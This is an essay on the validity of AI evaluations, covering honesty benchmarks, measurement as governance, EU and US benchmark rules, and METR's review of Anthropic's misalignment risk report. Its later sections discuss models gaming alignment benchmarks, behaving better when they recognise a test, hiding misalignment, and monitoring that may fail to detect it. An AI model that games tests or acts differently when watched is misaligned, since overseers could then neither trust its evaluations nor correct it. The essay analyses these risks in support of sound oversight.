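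Training on a test doesn't always invalidate it. If the developer's training had also reduced lies to customers from 3 in 100 to 1 in 200, the higher score would have reflected a real improvement. Outsiders can't distinguish the two outcomes from the score alone, and they rarely know how a developer trained its model. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies report results on various alignment benchmarks (tests of whether models behave as intended), but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game them. A developer that publishes an honesty score should therefore disclose any training on similar material.

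### Choosing a measure as an act of governance

Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, agrees with Messick and extends the argument to the people who design measures. Whoever decides how to measure something is often also deciding how an institution will treat people, usually without saying so. For example, programmers who store gender as one of two options, and let people open an account only if they choose one, are making a rule about who can join a website, though they may think of it as a detail of the database.

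In another of Jacobs's examples, a company wants to promote its best employees and measures quality by average salary over the past three years. If the company has paid women less for the same work, women score lower than men who do equally good work. Using the measure can then widen the pay gap. Suppose two employees do equally good work for $60,000 and $50,000 a year. The better-paid one gets the promotion and a 10% rise, so the gap between them grows from $10,000 to $16,000, and the same person will lead by more in the next round of scores. Past salary was a poor measure of quality from the start, so by Messick's criterion this harm counts against the measure's validity.

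Jacobs applies the same reasoning to judgements about AI systems, such as whether one is fair, robust or responsible. If a company declares a system fair by a narrow definition, the label can make unequal results look acceptable and discourage people from examining them. Similarly, if a government required every chatbot to score 95% on a test that ignores lies of omission, it would in effect be ruling that such lies don't matter.

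The argument shows that choosing a measure can be a political decision, and that the people it affects have a claim to know who made it and why. It doesn't settle the dispute with Popham, who could accept all of this without calling it validity. Jacobs cares less about the name, and says people can question a system's assumptions without knowing the terms for different kinds of validity.

### Whether to build the system at all

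Developers often ask about validity only after they have built something. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should ask beforehand, when they can still abandon the project. They object that many ethics checklists are designed to check whether a team has done everything necessary before release, which takes the release for granted. They want teams to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate for the task.

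They propose three questions for a team building software that predicts, for example, whether a defendant will commit another crime before trial. Do the available data contain a measure of what the team wants to predict? If so, is the resulting model compatible with the values of the people it affects? And does the team understand how the system will perform as circumstances change and people react to its predictions?

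A failure on the first question can make the others very hard to answer, which is why Coston and colleagues call validity a prerequisite for fairness. Suppose that in each of two districts, 100 of every 1,000 released defendants reoffend, but the police arrest 60 of those 100 in the first district and 30 in the second. A model that predicted these arrests perfectly would make no errors when checked against the arrest records, so it would pass any audit that compared the two districts' error rates on those records. Yet it would rate defendants in the first district as twice as dangerous as those in the second. Auditors could find the problem only by asking whether arrests are a fair measure of crime.

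Developers can sometimes defend a substitute measure with other evidence. Coston and colleagues describe the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home after a report of abuse or neglect. Its defenders showed that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries, so they considered removal a reasonable substitute for harm. This evidence is useful, but Coston and colleagues cite a warning that a second measure may share the first one's weaknesses. If poorer families were more likely both to lose a child to foster care and to take a child to an emergency department, the two measures would agree partly because of poverty.

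The same approach could stop some projects involving language models. A company that wants to block a chatbot's answers whenever a lie detector flags them should first ask whether anyone has reliable examples of the kind of lie it wants to detect. Nobody has reliable examples of lies that serve a model's own goals.

Coston and colleagues cite Messick's broad concept of validity, but their own scheme is closer to Popham's. They define a valid measure as one that closely reflects what its designer meant to measure, and they treat stakeholders' values separately. They also class people's strategic reactions to a system as a threat to reliability, so they would presumably treat training on an honesty test as a reliability problem, whereas Jacobs would put it under consequential validity. This suggests that which category a scheme puts the problem in matters less than whether the scheme includes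 it.

### What official documents ask for

Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which rules apply to a model. Article 51, as adopted in 2024, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators assess these capabilities with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The European Commission can also classify a model this way by its own decision. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

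The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is easier to enforce than one based on capability, which is a construct, because anyone with the training records can count operations. But the count is only loosely related to capability, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks, and a developer can argue that its model is an exception. In Jacobs's terms, choosing the number was an act of governance, because it determines which companies have the extra duties by default.

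Using benchmarks this way also reverses the incentive in the honesty example, because a developer that wants to avoid the extra duties would benefit from a low score. The guide to automated evaluation by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers part of this problem under "capability elicitation", or getting a model to show what it can do. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so an evaluator looking for the limits of a model's ability may have to try several prompts and should record each change. Trying too many, however, can fit the procedure to one particular test.

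Developers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The International Network notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Coston and colleagues describe internal validity as the degree to which a study's claims hold in the study's own setting. Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

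These requirements are sensible, but they leave out construct validity. Suppose an evaluator shows that a model gives evasive answers in a test because of how it was prompted, that it is also evasive with real customers, and that another laboratory gets the same result. The evaluator could meet all three requirements and still be wrong to call the model dishonest, because a model can evade a question without lying.

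The US guidance is still developing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a first draft of its voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March, and the International Network's July guide still refers readers to the draft. NIST also asked when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other evaluations, which is a question about use that can't be answered from accuracy alone.

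The International Network writes for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It asks them to justify their choice of tasks, compare a benchmark with others for similar abilities, and discuss the benchmark's limitations as a measure of the construct. It also asks them to check automatic marking against human judgements on a representative sample. The purpose of a test also affects the choice of scoring. For example, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants might care most about not missing good candidates, or about not passing unqualified ones.

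However, the guide explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. If validity is a property of the conclusions people draw, nobody can judge it at the stages the guide covers. The Network may have reasonably decided to cover one stage at a time, and NIST's draft does deal with analysis and reporting. The guide also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do. It therefore offers no specific guidance on honesty tests, although its advice on defining constructs still applies to them.

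### A review of one company's risk report

A developer's claim that its models are safe depends on many tests, so a reviewer has to judge several inferences separately. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means that a model has goals or tendencies its developer didn't intend.

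Anthropic divides its case into numbered claims. It claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment Anthropic hasn't noticed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent various kinds of harm. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different inferences, one about the level of risk and the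 other about whether the models are misaligned.

| Judgement in the review | Inference it concerns |
|---|---|
| The risk was probably low | From limited capabilities to a small chance of catastrophe in July 2026 |
| The report can't confidently rule out misalignment | From tests and training history to the models' goals and tendencies |
| The methods might not detect a higher risk | From a finding of low risk to the risk really being low |
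| Monitoring seemed weaker than public evidence suggested | From published evidence to how well the safeguards work |

Some invented numbers show how the first two judgements combine. Suppose a misaligned model would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage. The overall risk from misalignment is then at most 1 in 10,000, even if the model is certainly misaligned. If a later model would have a 1 in 10 chance, then with the same uncertainty about its goals, the overall risk could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 10. METR's agreement in October is therefore weak support for releasing a much more capable model.

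Anthropic rates unnoticed severe misalignment as "very unlikely" based on four arguments: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each argument alone leads it only to "somewhat unlikely" or "unlikely", but together they can support a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. If models recognise tests and behave better in them, however, this could undermine both the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

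Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, a problem similar to the one with lie detectors. If a method would give a low estimate whether or not the real risk was high, the estimate isn't evidence either way. Cotra argues that no company yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so the weakness isn't unique to Anthropic.

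Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could see examples that the public couldn't, and these lowered their opinion of the monitoring. METR's (2026) earlier review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 also drew on METR's own measurements of the model and on preliminary results from unreleased evaluations.

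Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review but removed nothing from it. Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and improved their methods after the company's comments, but kept their conclusions. A company with a veto can still influence what the public learns without editing a review, because readers can't know about a review it blocked. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for future work.

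METR had much wider access for a second review, which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible too, since such a threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low. But their practical consequences differ, because a company could use the finding of low risk to justify carrying on as before, whereas crossing the threshold is supposed to make it take further precautions. The wording of the threshold therefore matters as much as the test results, and Anthropic both wrote the threshold and updated it in the Risk Report.
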